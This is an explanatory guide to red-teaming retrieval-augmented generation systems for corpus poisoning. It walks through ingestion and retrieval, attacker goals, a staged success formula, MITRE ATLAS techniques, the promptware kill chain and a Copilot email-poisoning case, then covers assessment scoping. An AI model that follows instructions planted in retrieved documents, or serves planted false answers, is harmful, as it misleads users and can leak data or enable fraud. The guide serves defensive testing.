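# Attack playbooks for RAG poisoning in red-team assessments

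## How RAG works and what it means to poison it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using passages retrieved from a document collection, called the corpus. A research team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in 2020. RAG gives a model information missing from its training data, such as recent events and a company's internal documents, without retraining. It also gives anyone who can write to the corpus some influence over the answers. RAG poisoning means adding or altering corpus content so that the system produces an output the attacker wants.

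Organisations that run such systems can authorise a red team to attack them and find the weak points before a real attacker does. To test for RAG poisoning, the team places harmless documents and tracks how far they get through the system. An attack playbook lists the steps of that test in order.

### One document, one question

Suppose a company's IT help desk runs an assistant built on RAG, and a technician writes a wiki page about the VPN. Overnight, a connector program collects the new page. A parser turns it into plain text and discards the menus and layout. Another program cuts the text into chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as single units. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes chunk size as a compromise, because a large chunk buries its main point and a small one breaks up the meaning. A warning such as "never do this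 on a shared computer" is useless if it ends up in a different chunk from the step it refers to.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores the vector in an index with a pointer to the text. Collecting, parsing, splitting and indexing together make up ingestion, which happens before anyone asks a question. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) separates this offline phase from the online phase that starts with a query.

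Some days later an employee asks the assistant how to reset a VPN password. The retriever, the component that ranks chunks by their relevance to a query, turns the question into a vector too and finds the chunks whose vectors lie closest. In many systems a second model, the reranker, then reorders this shortlist by comparing the question with each candidate in finer detail, which is practical for ten candidates but not for a million. In the test pipeline from *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the retriever hands ten candidates to the reranker, and the best five, called the top-k (here k = 5), go on to the language model.

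The software now assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the top-k chunks and the employee's question. The prompt has a size limit, so some of this text may be cut. Palanisamy and colleagues consider this packing step a neglected weakness because ordering and truncation determine which evidence the model receives. The model writes an answer from the assembled text, and the employee reads it, perhaps with a link to the wiki page underneath.

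### How similarity search ranks chunks

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of corpus attacks, defines the retriever's score for a question Q and a text T as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)). Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders that turn the question and the text into vectors (they can be the same model), and Sim measures how close the two vectors are. A common choice for Sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

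In a toy example with two numbers per vector, the question "How do I reset my VPN password?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the index holds three chunks. Every vector has length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

| Chunk | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "To reset a VPN password, open the account portal." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| B: "The VPN runs only on company laptops." | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
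| C: "The canteen opens at eight." | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.00 |

With k = 2, the system sends chunks A and B to the model, but not C. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

That calculation doesn't check whether a chunk is true. If chunk A named the wrong portal, its score would hardly change. A chunk's rank also depends on what else is in the corpus. If a tester adds a marker document (a harmless, uniquely identifiable document used to trace content through the system) whose only chunk is a note on VPN passwords with the vector (0.96, 0.28), that chunk scores about 0.94. It takes second place and pushes B out of the top two, although B hasn't changed. In a corpus with ten better pages on VPN passwords, the same marker would rank eleventh and the model would never receive it. A retrieval result from one corpus is therefore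 weak evidence of what would happen in another.

Retrieval in production systems is more complicated. Mu and colleagues describe hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching, as the mainstream approach, and a reranker can then reorder the results.

### What an attacker might want

The attacker's simplest aim is to make the system give a false answer. In the attack Zou and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses a target question and a target answer. In their example, the system names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. A criminal would have more use for a false answer at the help desk, which could be a wrong phone number for password resets.

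An answer can be biased without containing a false statement. For example, when an employee asks which of the approved laptops to order, the assistant might keep favouring one supplier. This bias is harder to score than a false fact because there is no reference answer to compare with, and defences designed for facts can miss it. *RAGuard* (2026), which presents a defence against fabricated facts in the corpus, excludes opinion manipulation because its detection signal is uninformative for questions with several acceptable answers. Anyone buying a defence because it performs well against false answers should ask whether it also works against biased ones.

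An attacker may also want the assistant to give no answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can make a RAG system decline a particular query. Users may not notice such an attack, since assistants often say they lack the information. The 2024 paper calls its attack jamming, but *RAGuard* uses "retrieval jamming" to mean flooding the corpus with irrelevant passages so that the relevant ones drop out of the results.

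A poisoned document can also contain an instruction that the model follows. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, instead of typing them in as its user. A retrieved chunk is supposed to be reference material, but it sits in the same prompt as the company's own instructions, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the problem to this mixing of data and instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scammer who emails a hidden instruction to someone whose assistant summarises mail, so that the summary contains a malicious link. An injected instruction can also produce a false answer or a refusal, and NIST lists leaks of private data among the possible results. The harm depends heavily on what the assistant can do, so a help-desk bot that resets accounts poses a greater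 risk than one that only writes text.

Any of these aims can be narrow or broad. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) separates targeted attacks, which seek a specific response to chosen questions, from untargeted ones, which degrade answers overall. The difference affects test design because a targeted attack on one question will barely change an average over a thousand questions.

### Corpus, training data and the user's own prompt

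The word "poisoning" comes from an older attack in which someone tampers with a model's training data, and the damage ends up in the model's weights. RAG poisoning doesn't change the weights and, according to *TRIS* (2026), requires only access to the corpus. To fix it, the owner of the corpus has to find and remove the poisoned content, but doesn't have to retrain the model. Until then, the content stays active for every user whose question retrieves it. Palanisamy and colleagues say this persistence distinguishes poisoning from a one-off prompt attack.

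In RAG poisoning, the attacker writes to the corpus and may never open the assistant. Someone else asks the question and gets the bad answer. This differs from direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat.

Sources disagree on how RAG poisoning relates to prompt injection. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. Zou and colleagues treat prompt injection as a separate method that their own attack outperforms, and *RAGuard* excludes it. A planted document that contains an instruction is both RAG poisoning and indirect prompt injection, but one that only states a wrong phone number is RAG poisoning alone. A test for injected instructions does not cover the second kind, so a report of "no prompt injection found" may have left the larger part of the problem untested.

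### Why the attack is a chain

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that planted text has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be among the top-k for the target question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the target answer once it is in the prompt. More recent work keeps this pair; *ShieldRAG* (2026) likewise requires an attack to affect both retrieval and generation. But both papers grant the attacker the ability to insert documents. That is a fair assumption for studying retrieval and generation, and an assessor of a real system cannot make it, because whether an outsider's document gets into the index is one of the things the client wants to know. So the chain needs another link at the front:

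P(success) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(effect | retrieved)

In words, the chance that the attack works is the chance that the content gets into the index, times the chance that it reaches the model once indexed, times the chance that it changes the outcome once it reaches the model. The vertical bar means "given". "Retrieved" has to mean that the chunk survived the reranker and the packing step, and "effect" has to mean a change in the outcome, since a model can give a wrong answer without the attack. The events need not be independent, because each probability after the first is conditional on the event before it.

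The success rate a team measures depends on where its test starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marker has a 0.2 chance of entering the index, a 0.5 chance of being retrieved once indexed, and a 0.9 chance of affecting the answer once retrieved. The full attack then succeeds 9% of the time. On the same system, a team that starts with its marker already in the index would measure 45%, and a team that pastes the marker straight into the prompt would measure 90%. Yin and colleagues found that earlier studies of attacks on product recommendations had always given the attacked document directly to the model. When they re-indexed the altered documents and ran the whole pipeline, some of the alterations had made the documents less likely to be retrieved. A team therefore cannot estimate risk by multiplying the retrieval rate of a bland marker by the effect rate of a much more aggressive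 text.

P(indexed) needs the most care because it depends on the attacker. For an employee who can edit the wiki, it is close to 1. For an outsider who must get past a reviewer, it may be small, but outsiders can try more than once. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.2 chance of success, give about an 89% chance that at least one gets through. That raises the product calculated above from 9% to about 40%, not counting any advantage from having several copies in the index.

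The formula covers only planted content. An attacker with editing rights could instead delete the genuine VPN page, or rewrite it until it no longer matches the question. Palanisamy and colleagues mention deleting critical evidence as one way to tamper with an index stored on a device. Such attacks work by removing a chunk from the results, so a team that tracks only its own markers will miss them.

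### Red-team assessments and playbooks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, similarly described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ..." (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and criticizes many exercises for testing the model and neglecting the production system around it. This neglect is especially serious for RAG, since two of the three factors in the chain depend on parts of the system outside the language model.

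A benchmark runs a fixed set of test items and returns a score, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing products. A red team adapts its tests to one system and looks for what the fixed items miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's red team, state that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking", though they consider the two complementary. The distinction has blurred in practice, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points to automated red teaming, which can look much like a benchmark run. An assessor can tell the two apart by checking whether the test went through the client's own ingestion, retriever and permissions. A team that runs a public set of poisoned passages against a standard retriever in a laboratory has run a benchmark, even if it was sold as a red-team assessment.

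The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly where testers had limited access or resources. The help desk's owner therefore needs to know what the team tried, in what order, and how far each attempt got, and a playbook makes that possible.

*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a 2023 specification from the industry standards body OASIS, defines a playbook as a workflow of security steps that follow a logical process. Its "attack playbook" covers the steps of a penetration test or of an exercise that imitates an adversary. It can include the specific actions that fall within the test's scope and rules of engagement, the written limits on what testers may do. A list of vulnerabilities, by contrast, might include the entry "wiki accepts pages without review", which doesn't show whether such a page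 would reach the answers employees get.

A playbook turns the entry into ordered stages, each with preconditions, evidence to collect and a rule for stopping. For the help desk, one stage might have a tester submit a marker document through the ordinary wiki form, after the owner has agreed in writing and someone has confirmed how to remove the document. The evidence is the marker's record in the index, and the tester stops if the marker appears in an answer to a real employee. If a reviewer rejects the page, the team records that the control worked and asks the owner to place the marker directly in the index so the team can still test retrieval. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they run in a new environment, and a RAG playbook will because ranking depends heavily on the other documents in the corpus.

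## The stages of an attack and what each assumes

The three-factor formula describes a document's path through the system. Security teams more often classify an attack by what the attacker does at each step, and a client may well receive findings sorted that way. Two published schemes cover RAG poisoning, but neither matches the three factors exactly.

### Four techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists each attack technique under one or more tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for using it. Four techniques in release 2026.07 cover most of a RAG poisoning attack (MITRE, 2026).

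| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Finds out which data sources the system uses, from public documentation or from references in its answers | Reconnaissance |
| Retrieval Content Crafting | Writes content that users' queries will retrieve and that will influence those users | Resource Development |
| RAG Poisoning | Puts malicious content into indexed data so that it contaminates later conversations | Persistence |
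| False RAG Entry Injection | Places an imitation document inside an ordinary one, so that the model takes it for a separate search result | Defense Evasion |

Resource Development means preparing materials for the attack, and Persistence means keeping a foothold. Planted text provides a foothold for as long as it stays in the index. ATLAS lists getting a malicious prompt in through an email or a support ticket as a separate technique, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, under both Initial Access and Persistence. One planted ticket can therefore match two techniques, so the number of ATLAS labels in a report is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses.

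False RAG Entry Injection exploits the marks that software puts in a prompt to show where each retrieved passage begins and ends. If a planted document imitates those marks, the model can read one passage as two, and the second may carry an invented title, author and date. The false passage has no record of its own in the index, so the owner can't delete it directly, and MITRE warns that it gets past data-monitoring tools. The attacker first has to learn what the marks look like.

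Retrieval is not one of the four ATLAS techniques, because ATLAS lists attackers' actions and the system does the retrieving. A team could therefore exercise all four techniques and label its findings correctly without recording whether its marker reached the top-k results.

ATLAS rates all four techniques "Demonstrated", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as having worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. The grade below, "Feasible", requires only success in a research setting, and the grade above, "Realized", requires use by a threat actor in a real incident. The rating is a good reason to test for these techniques, but it doesn't measure how often criminals use them.

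In a 2024 exercise that used all four stages, researchers at the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches a company's email and files. They learned that Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, even if nobody opens it. They probed Copilot to find out how its prompts separate one passage from another, wrote text to match particular questions, and developed their injected instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of the product. Then they sent an email to someone at the target organisation. When that person asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot drew on the email, which contained fraudulent bank details.

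MITRE's case study divides the exercise into 14 steps, and the four techniques appear at steps 1, 5, 9 and 10, in the same order as in the table. Other steps don't follow the order of the ATLAS columns, so a team would be mistaken to use the columns as a left-to-right schedule. ATLAS lists Execution before Persistence, but here the injected instructions ran only after the poisoned email was in the index. ATLAS also lists Discovery tenth, but the researchers did it at steps 3 and 4.

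Zenity Labs says the case study came out of its collaboration with MITRE, through which many of its techniques also entered ATLAS. The close match between the case study and ATLAS is therefore not independent evidence that these four techniques are the right way to divide the subject.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain describes an attack as a series of steps, so that defenders can look for places to break it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose one for "promptware", their name for prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an application built on a language model. It has seven stages:

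1. Initial access: injected instructions reach the model.
2. Privilege escalation, or jailbreaking: the instructions overcome the model's safety training or its operator's restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance: the planted prompt makes the model reveal what data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive beyond one response, either in the assistant's memory or in documents it retrieves.
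5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised assistant.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or does other harm.

Brodt and colleagues also classify retrieval poisoning under persistence. They distinguish instructions in a document, which take effect only when a query retrieves them, from instructions in the assistant's long-term memory, which enter every later conversation. They say a planted document reactivates probabilistically, and that probability is P(retrieved | indexed) in the formula.

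The two schemes use "reconnaissance" for different activities. In ATLAS, the attacker looks for indexed sources before planting anything. In the kill chain, the attacker uses the planted prompt to gather information after it has reached the model, which is closer to what ATLAS calls Discovery. If a team reports that it "tested reconnaissance", the client should ask which kind. The ATLAS kind matters more for RAG poisoning because the attacker needs to know what the system indexes to decide where to plant text.

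The first stage causes a bigger problem for an assessor because it contains two of the formula's three factors. Brodt and colleagues define initial access as everything from the attacker's first move to the moment the text is in the model's context. For a planted wiki page, this includes ingestion, ranking, reranking and packing. The help desk's owner could not tell from "initial access blocked" whether a reviewer rejected the page or the retriever ranked it eleventh. The kill chain also centres on injected instructions, but a page that only gives a wrong phone number contains no instructions.

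The evidence for the kill chain is a review of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The paper's count of those that crossed four or more stages is at least 21 in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction. A row-by-row count of its incident table gives 22.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |
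| Total | 36 | 22 |

The introduction's fifteen is evidently the figure for the latest period alone. No case went beyond five stages.

The increase is real within the sample, but the cases were selected for prominence, so it may partly reflect what researchers chose to attempt and publish. The number of stages is also a weak measure of sophistication. A stored document whose instruction overrides a restriction and leaks data already counts as four stages, because it reaches the model, escalates, persists and does harm.

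Nine of the 36 cases persist through retrieval. Eight involve stolen data, and the ninth involves surveillance and control of household devices. None lists a false answer as its outcome, and the Copilot bank-details exercise isn't in the table. The review therefore supports testing for injected instructions in retrieved documents, but it doesn't help much in judging how common or serious false answers are.

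Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". Their table of 36 cases shows stages being skipped, with reconnaissance in one case and command and control in two. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe one attack by calendar invitation and another by email, neither of which included those two stages. Some of the order is fixed, though, because command and control can't happen without persistence.

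### What each stage takes for granted

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For RAG poisoning, five assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and access matter most, and their importance varies with the stage of the attack.

| Assumption | Getting into the index | Being retrieved | Changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to a source | Decides whether the attack can start | Matters if the system filters or ranks by author, source or permission | Matters if the model or the reader trusts some sources more |
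| What the attacker knows of the retriever and model | Little help here; knowledge of the parser and the review process counts for more | Knowledge of the retriever and reranker helps the text rank | Knowledge of the model and the prompt layout helps the text take effect |
| Whether the attacker can query the system | Cited sources show where to write | Answers can show whether the text is reaching the model | The attacker can see the effect and revise the text |
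| How many documents the attacker can add | More attempts, but more chance that someone notices | More of the top-k places | More passages that agree, and less room for genuine ones |
| Whether the attacker can predict the user's question | Not needed | Helps the text match the query | Helps the attacker choose an answer that fits |

Like Zou and colleagues, the attack paper *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker has write access, but it states that whether a particular deployment allows this is "outside the scope of the evaluation". *DenialRAG* (2026) lists places where it might be allowed, including Wikipedia, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties.

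Some of these routes are much easier than others. In the Copilot exercise, an outsider needed only an email address, because incoming mail went straight into the index. At the help desk, the same outsider would need a wiki account, which an employee already has. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* reports that an attack University of Texas researchers devised against assistants such as Copilot also requires only basic access. The assumption that an attacker can write to the corpus could therefore hold for almost anyone or almost no one, depending on the source.

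Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must predict about users' questions. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker knows the target questions in advance. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes attacks in which the attacker needs to predict only a trigger, such as a particular word, because the planted text is retrieved when a query contains it. The same survey covers attacks that use a small shared set of texts to target many questions, and notes that their success depends on how well the attacker's sample of questions represents what users ask. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker knows neither the wording nor the topic of users' queries, and adds a single document about one fact in the hope that it will match whatever people ask about that fact.

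### Published threat models compared

Most of the attack papers assume that the attacker can add documents to the corpus but can't change or delete existing ones, and can't tamper with the retriever or the model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) likewise formalises RAG data poisoning as an attack that works entirely by adding documents.

The papers differ on almost every other assumption about the attacker. The attacker in *Confundo* (2026) knows nothing about the target system and can't query it. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), the attacker sends six exploratory queries through the public chat, adds one document, and sends one more query to see the result. Two defence papers, *Cordon-MAS* (2026) and *RAGSentinel* (2026), assume the attacker knows what type of retriever the system uses. In Zou and colleagues' white-box setting, which *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During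 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also adopts, the attacker has the retriever's parameters.

| Threat model | Knowledge of the system and access to it | Documents | User's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confundo* | No knowledge, no queries | Can only prepare documents for later ingestion | Fixed in advance |
| *MIRAGE* | Corpus, retriever, model and standing instructions all unknown | One | Unknown, even by topic |
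| *ToxicRAG* | Doesn't use the retriever's identity or the model's outputs | One per question | Known |
| *Logic Hijacking of RAG* | No internal access; seven chat queries | One | Known |
| *Cordon-MAS* | Retriever type, preprocessing steps and model family | Typically one to five, where the system retrieves ten | Attacker chooses the targets |
| *RAGSentinel* | Retriever family, subject area of the corpus, and the possible presence of a defence | Fewer than half of those retrieved | Known |
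| Zou and colleagues, white-box | Retriever's parameters | A set number per question | Known |

The rows aren't strictly ordered from weakest to strongest attacker. The *Confundo* attacker can't query the system but knows the question, whereas the *MIRAGE* attacker doesn't know the question. Which attacker is weaker depends on the deployment, because questions are easy to guess for a password-reset assistant but much harder for a legal research tool.

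The label "black-box" covers much of this variation. In Zou and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker can't query the retriever. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* also classes attacks that exploit observed retriever preferences as black-box. *InceptionRAG* (2026) calls its setting strictly black-box and lets the attacker use the language model through its public interface. *Cordon-MAS* says it adopts the *Confundo* threat model, but its "black-box knowledge" includes the retriever type, preprocessing steps and model family, all of which the main *Confundo* threat model withholds. A client who reads "black-box test" in a proposal should ask about each of the five assumptions separately.

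*DisarmRAG* (2025) describes an attack on the software supply chain, which belongs to a different kind of assessment. The attacker edits the retriever itself and distributes the altered version through a public model repository, from which a victim may install it as a drop-in replacement. Harmless markers in the corpus are unlikely to reveal the attack, because the altered retriever misbehaves on the attacker's chosen query, so the owner needs to check where the retriever came from.

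### What one changed assumption does to a result

Suppose a team has a marker in the help desk's index, and it reaches the model 90% of the time when an employee asks the exact question the team expected. For other wordings of the same question, it reaches the model 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If one employee in ten uses the expected wording, the exposure rate, which is the share of test queries for which the planted content reaches the model, is

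0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

The team could report 90% or 36% from the same system and the same marker. If the help desk then added a button with the suggested question "How do I reset my VPN password?" and most people clicked it, eight in ten queries might use the expected wording, which would raise the exposure rate to 78%. The attacker's assumption about wording would then hold for most queries, even though the retriever and the corpus had not changed.

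Query access determines who can carry out an attack. Anyone can send the seven chat queries in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* to a public customer-service bot. If only staff can use the help desk's assistant, the result applies to insiders and to outsiders who have stolen an account. If the assistant is an off-the-shelf product, an attacker without access to it can still practise on another copy, as Zenity's researchers did. The attacker can learn from that copy how the product builds its prompts, but not which genuine pages the planted text would have to outrank, because the copy doesn't contain the client's documents.

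An attacker can learn about the target's retriever without breaking in, for example from a technical blog post in which the company names its embedding model. *RefineRAG* (2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't know the target's configuration and prepares text against a public retriever, expecting it to work on others too. If the client uses that same public retriever, the attacker has in effect been working with the real one. If the client combines keyword search with a reranker, the assumption that the text will transfer is less safe, and the published result is weaker evidence that the attack would work.

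A defence's assumptions can fail if an attacker plants enough documents. *RAGSentinel* assumes that poisoned documents make up strictly less than half of the retrieved set, which means at most four when the system retrieves ten. The largest attacker budget in *Cordon-MAS* is five documents, so the assumption fails if all five are retrieved. With a top-k of five, it fails at three. A buyer should therefore compare the limit with the number of pages one person could add to the wiki before anyone noticed.

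### One sequence or separate tests

A team can run the stages as a single sequence, starting each attempt at the client's real entry point and continuing as far as it can. Or it can test each stage separately. For the stages after insertion, it would then use an assumed-access test, which starts with the marker already in the index.

The argument for a sequence is that each stage depends on the one before it. Attackers also gather information in that order. Zenity's researchers, for example, had to learn what Copilot indexed before they knew that an email would be enough. Testing each stage separately can also give a badly wrong overall success rate when different documents succeed at different stages.

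Here is an invented example with two kinds of document, in equal numbers, both of which always get retrieved once indexed:

| Document | Gets past the reviewer | Changes the answer once retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Pushy | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Average | 45% | 45% | 8% |

The true success rate is 8%, but a team that tests the stages separately and multiplies the averages gets about 20%, because the documents that change answers are mostly the ones the reviewer rejects.

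Testing the stages separately lets the team assess later ones even when an early one fails. If each submission has a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer, ten independent submissions will all fail about 35% of the time. A team that tested only in sequence would then have nothing to report about retrieval or effects, and the client might wrongly conclude that the system is safe. Schneier and colleagues recommend a defence that assumes initial access will occur and concentrates on breaking the chain at later steps. Testing such a defence means starting past the entry point. A sequence that ends with an outsider's rejected submission also has little bearing on what an employee with wiki access could do.

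Testing each stage separately is a better default than complete runs for finding weaknesses, because one strong control can't hide problems with the others. But separate tests are a poor basis for an overall success rate. To estimate that, the team needs at least some complete runs, in which the same document goes through every stage, and a record of where each run stopped.

If there is time for only one approach, the team should choose it based on the client's next decision. A client who is about to let contractors edit the wiki needs the later stages tested, because contractors will already be able to add text to it. But if the client wants to know whether an outsider could change an answer today, the team has to start with only the access an outsider would have.

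## Setting the scope and rules of an assessment

The scope of an assessment states which parts of a system the team may test, which attacks it will try and where each test starts. The rules of engagement limit how the team may run those tests. A RAG assessment needs unusually careful rules because once a test document is in the index, the assistant can serve it, like any other document, to anyone who asks a relevant question.

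### When to sign

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, released version 1.0 of its GenAI Red Teaming Manual in 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes its eight phases:

1. Planning and scoping: the team sets objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees the rules of engagement.
2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting: testers gather information about the target, for example by inferring the model family from the way it refuses requests.
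3. Surface mapping: they chart data flows, trust boundaries and every point where someone could influence the system.
4. Exploitation: they carry out attacks, including the poisoning of RAG knowledge bases.
5. Persistence and escalation: they check whether a compromise outlasts one chat session and can trigger restricted actions.
6. Post-exploitation and impact: they measure what data the attack exposed and how far the damage spreads.
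7. Evaluation and reporting: they score the results in a way that others can reproduce.
8. Post-engagement and remediation: they turn successful attacks into detection rules and regression tests.

The order of phases 1 and 3 is awkward for RAG because the team agrees the rules before it maps the data flows, and it needs the map to learn who owns each source and whose consent to get. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* likewise puts objectives and scope before understanding the system. A help desk might authorise tests of "the wiki" in phase 1, then discover in phase 3 that its assistant also indexes support tickets. Authorising the work in two stages solves this. The first signature lets the team read documentation and interview the system's owners, and the second, given once the map exists, lets it submit documents.

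Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 products, starts with what a system can do and where people use it, then works back from possible harms to the attacks that could cause them. For RAG, this is a better way to choose tests than starting with the attacks, because the harm from a planted page depends on what the assistant can do. The team also found that simple attacks often succeed, so a client can try a plainly worded page before paying for the most elaborate technique. It warns that securing an AI system is never complete, so the scope should state the dates of the test and the versions of the model, retriever and corpus.

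The manual's phases are more useful as a checklist for the contract, particularly for reporting and repair. Knowledge-base poisoning is a single item under the exploitation phase, so the scope of a RAG assessment has to split it into insertion, retrieval and effect.

### From a system diagram to a list of sources

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists what a team should collect first: the system diagram, the use cases, the data the system handles, its standing instructions and any filters on its inputs and outputs. The institute also suggests sorting components into commercial services, open-source software and in-house code, which shows how much of each the testers can inspect. If the help desk rents its search service, for example, the team may not be able to see which chunks the service ranked. It would then have only the finished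 answers and couldn't measure an exposure rate. The client should know this before paying for that measurement.

The team next traces every arrow that leads into the index back to the people who can write at the other end. For the help desk, the result might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Check before indexing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT wiki | Every employee, and contractors from next month | Occasional review | Test through the ordinary wiki form |
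| Closed support tickets | Anyone who emails the help desk | None | Test from an outside email address |
| HR policies | Three HR editors | A manager's approval | Start with a marker already in the index |
| VPN supplier's online manual | The supplier | None | Leave the website alone and imitate it with a marker in the index |

The second row is an example of what this exercise can find. If a connector collects closed tickets, an outsider can put text in the corpus by emailing the help desk, without a wiki account. Few people think of that as publishing, and the wiki's permission lists wouldn't show it.

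The list also needs to record who can read each source through the assistant. A planted page that only the IT team can open should not affect anyone else's answers if the permission filter works.

The owner then writes down what a bad answer could damage and whom it could harm. A wrong portal address puts employees' passwords at risk. A refusal wastes time, which matters little on most days but a lot during an outage. New employees are the most exposed because they don't yet know the right portal.

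### Seven scenarios from a Japanese exercise

The institute red-teamed a RAG system to make its guide more practical, and its example worksheet covers a chatbot that answers from a company's internal business data. The planners compared the system's design with known lists of weaknesses and wrote seven risk scenarios.

| Scenario | Overall risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R-1: A malicious prompt gets round the system's controls and leaks confidential data | High | Test |
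| R-2: Someone adds malicious data to the knowledge base and skews the answers | High | Test |
| R-3: A denial-of-service attack stops the system | High | Test |
| R-4: Malicious input produces harmful answers | At least medium | Test |
| R-5: Access rights for the chatbot and the documents don't match, so people see documents closed to them | Medium to low | Defer |
| R-6: An administrator uploads a document that users shouldn't see | High | Test |
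| R-7: Garbled or mistaken input makes the output unstable | Medium | Test |

To rank scenarios like these, the Japan AI Safety Institute offers a scale with up to three points for feasibility and three for impact.

| Points | Feasibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (high) | No special knowledge; common tools are enough | The whole system stops, or confidential data leaks directly |
| 2 (medium) | Basic technical knowledge and custom tools | Some functions stop for a time, or some data leaks |
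| 1 (low) | Advanced expertise, special privileges or a particular environment | Minor faults that normal operations can handle |

The two numbers add up to a score from 2 to 6. A score of 5 or 6 is high and requires action in the current system. A score of 3 or 4 is medium, and action can wait until the system is next replaced. A score of 2 requires no action.

The planners rated the feasibility of R-2, the poisoning scenario, as medium (2) because the attacker needs technical expertise and access to the process that updates the data. They rated its impact as high (3) because it would undermine trust in the whole system, possibly for a long time. The two scores add up to 5, a high overall risk.

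The medium rating for feasibility is open to question. The worksheet's likely attackers include ordinary employees who are allowed to register documents and managers who abuse their power to approve them. They already have access, and typing a false sentence into a document takes no technical skill. Their feasibility looks more like 3, for a total of 6. An outsider who first had to obtain special privileges would score 1 for feasibility and 4 in total, which is only medium. A single rating of 2 hides that difference, so a team that borrows the scale should score each attacker separately. For the help desk, the team would list "an employee edits the wiki" and "a stranger emails a ticket" on separate lines.

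The planners also named three groups of victims: new employees who depend on the knowledge base, middle managers who look up other departments' information, and executives who make company-wide decisions. A tester can turn that list directly into test questions.

The planners also said the chatbot needed high-quality data, but they excluded data quality from the red team's evaluation. That exclusion is risky for RAG because a false page is a data-quality problem whether an attacker or a careless colleague wrote it. A client who copies the template should make sure someone is responsible for checking the corpus.

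The planners assigned all these ratings by judgement before testing. The ratings are good enough to put scenarios in order, but a score of 6 does not mean three times the risk of a score of 2. A high-impact scenario also always rates at least medium, since its lowest possible total is 3 + 1 = 4.

### Why the planners deferred mismatched access rights

R-5 started with medium to high feasibility and high overall risk. After closer examination, the planners cut its feasibility to low because the environment did not manage access rights. The scenario requires two sets of permissions that disagree. If the system doesn't restrict documents by user, an attacker has no restriction to bypass.

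The impact stayed high. On the institute's published scale, high impact and low feasibility score 4, or medium, and a note on the worksheet sets medium as the minimum rating for adopting a scenario. The planners nonetheless recorded "medium to low" and deferred the scenario. Their decision didn't breach the institute's method, which offers the arithmetic as an example that organisations may replace, but it shows that the final choice rested on judgement.

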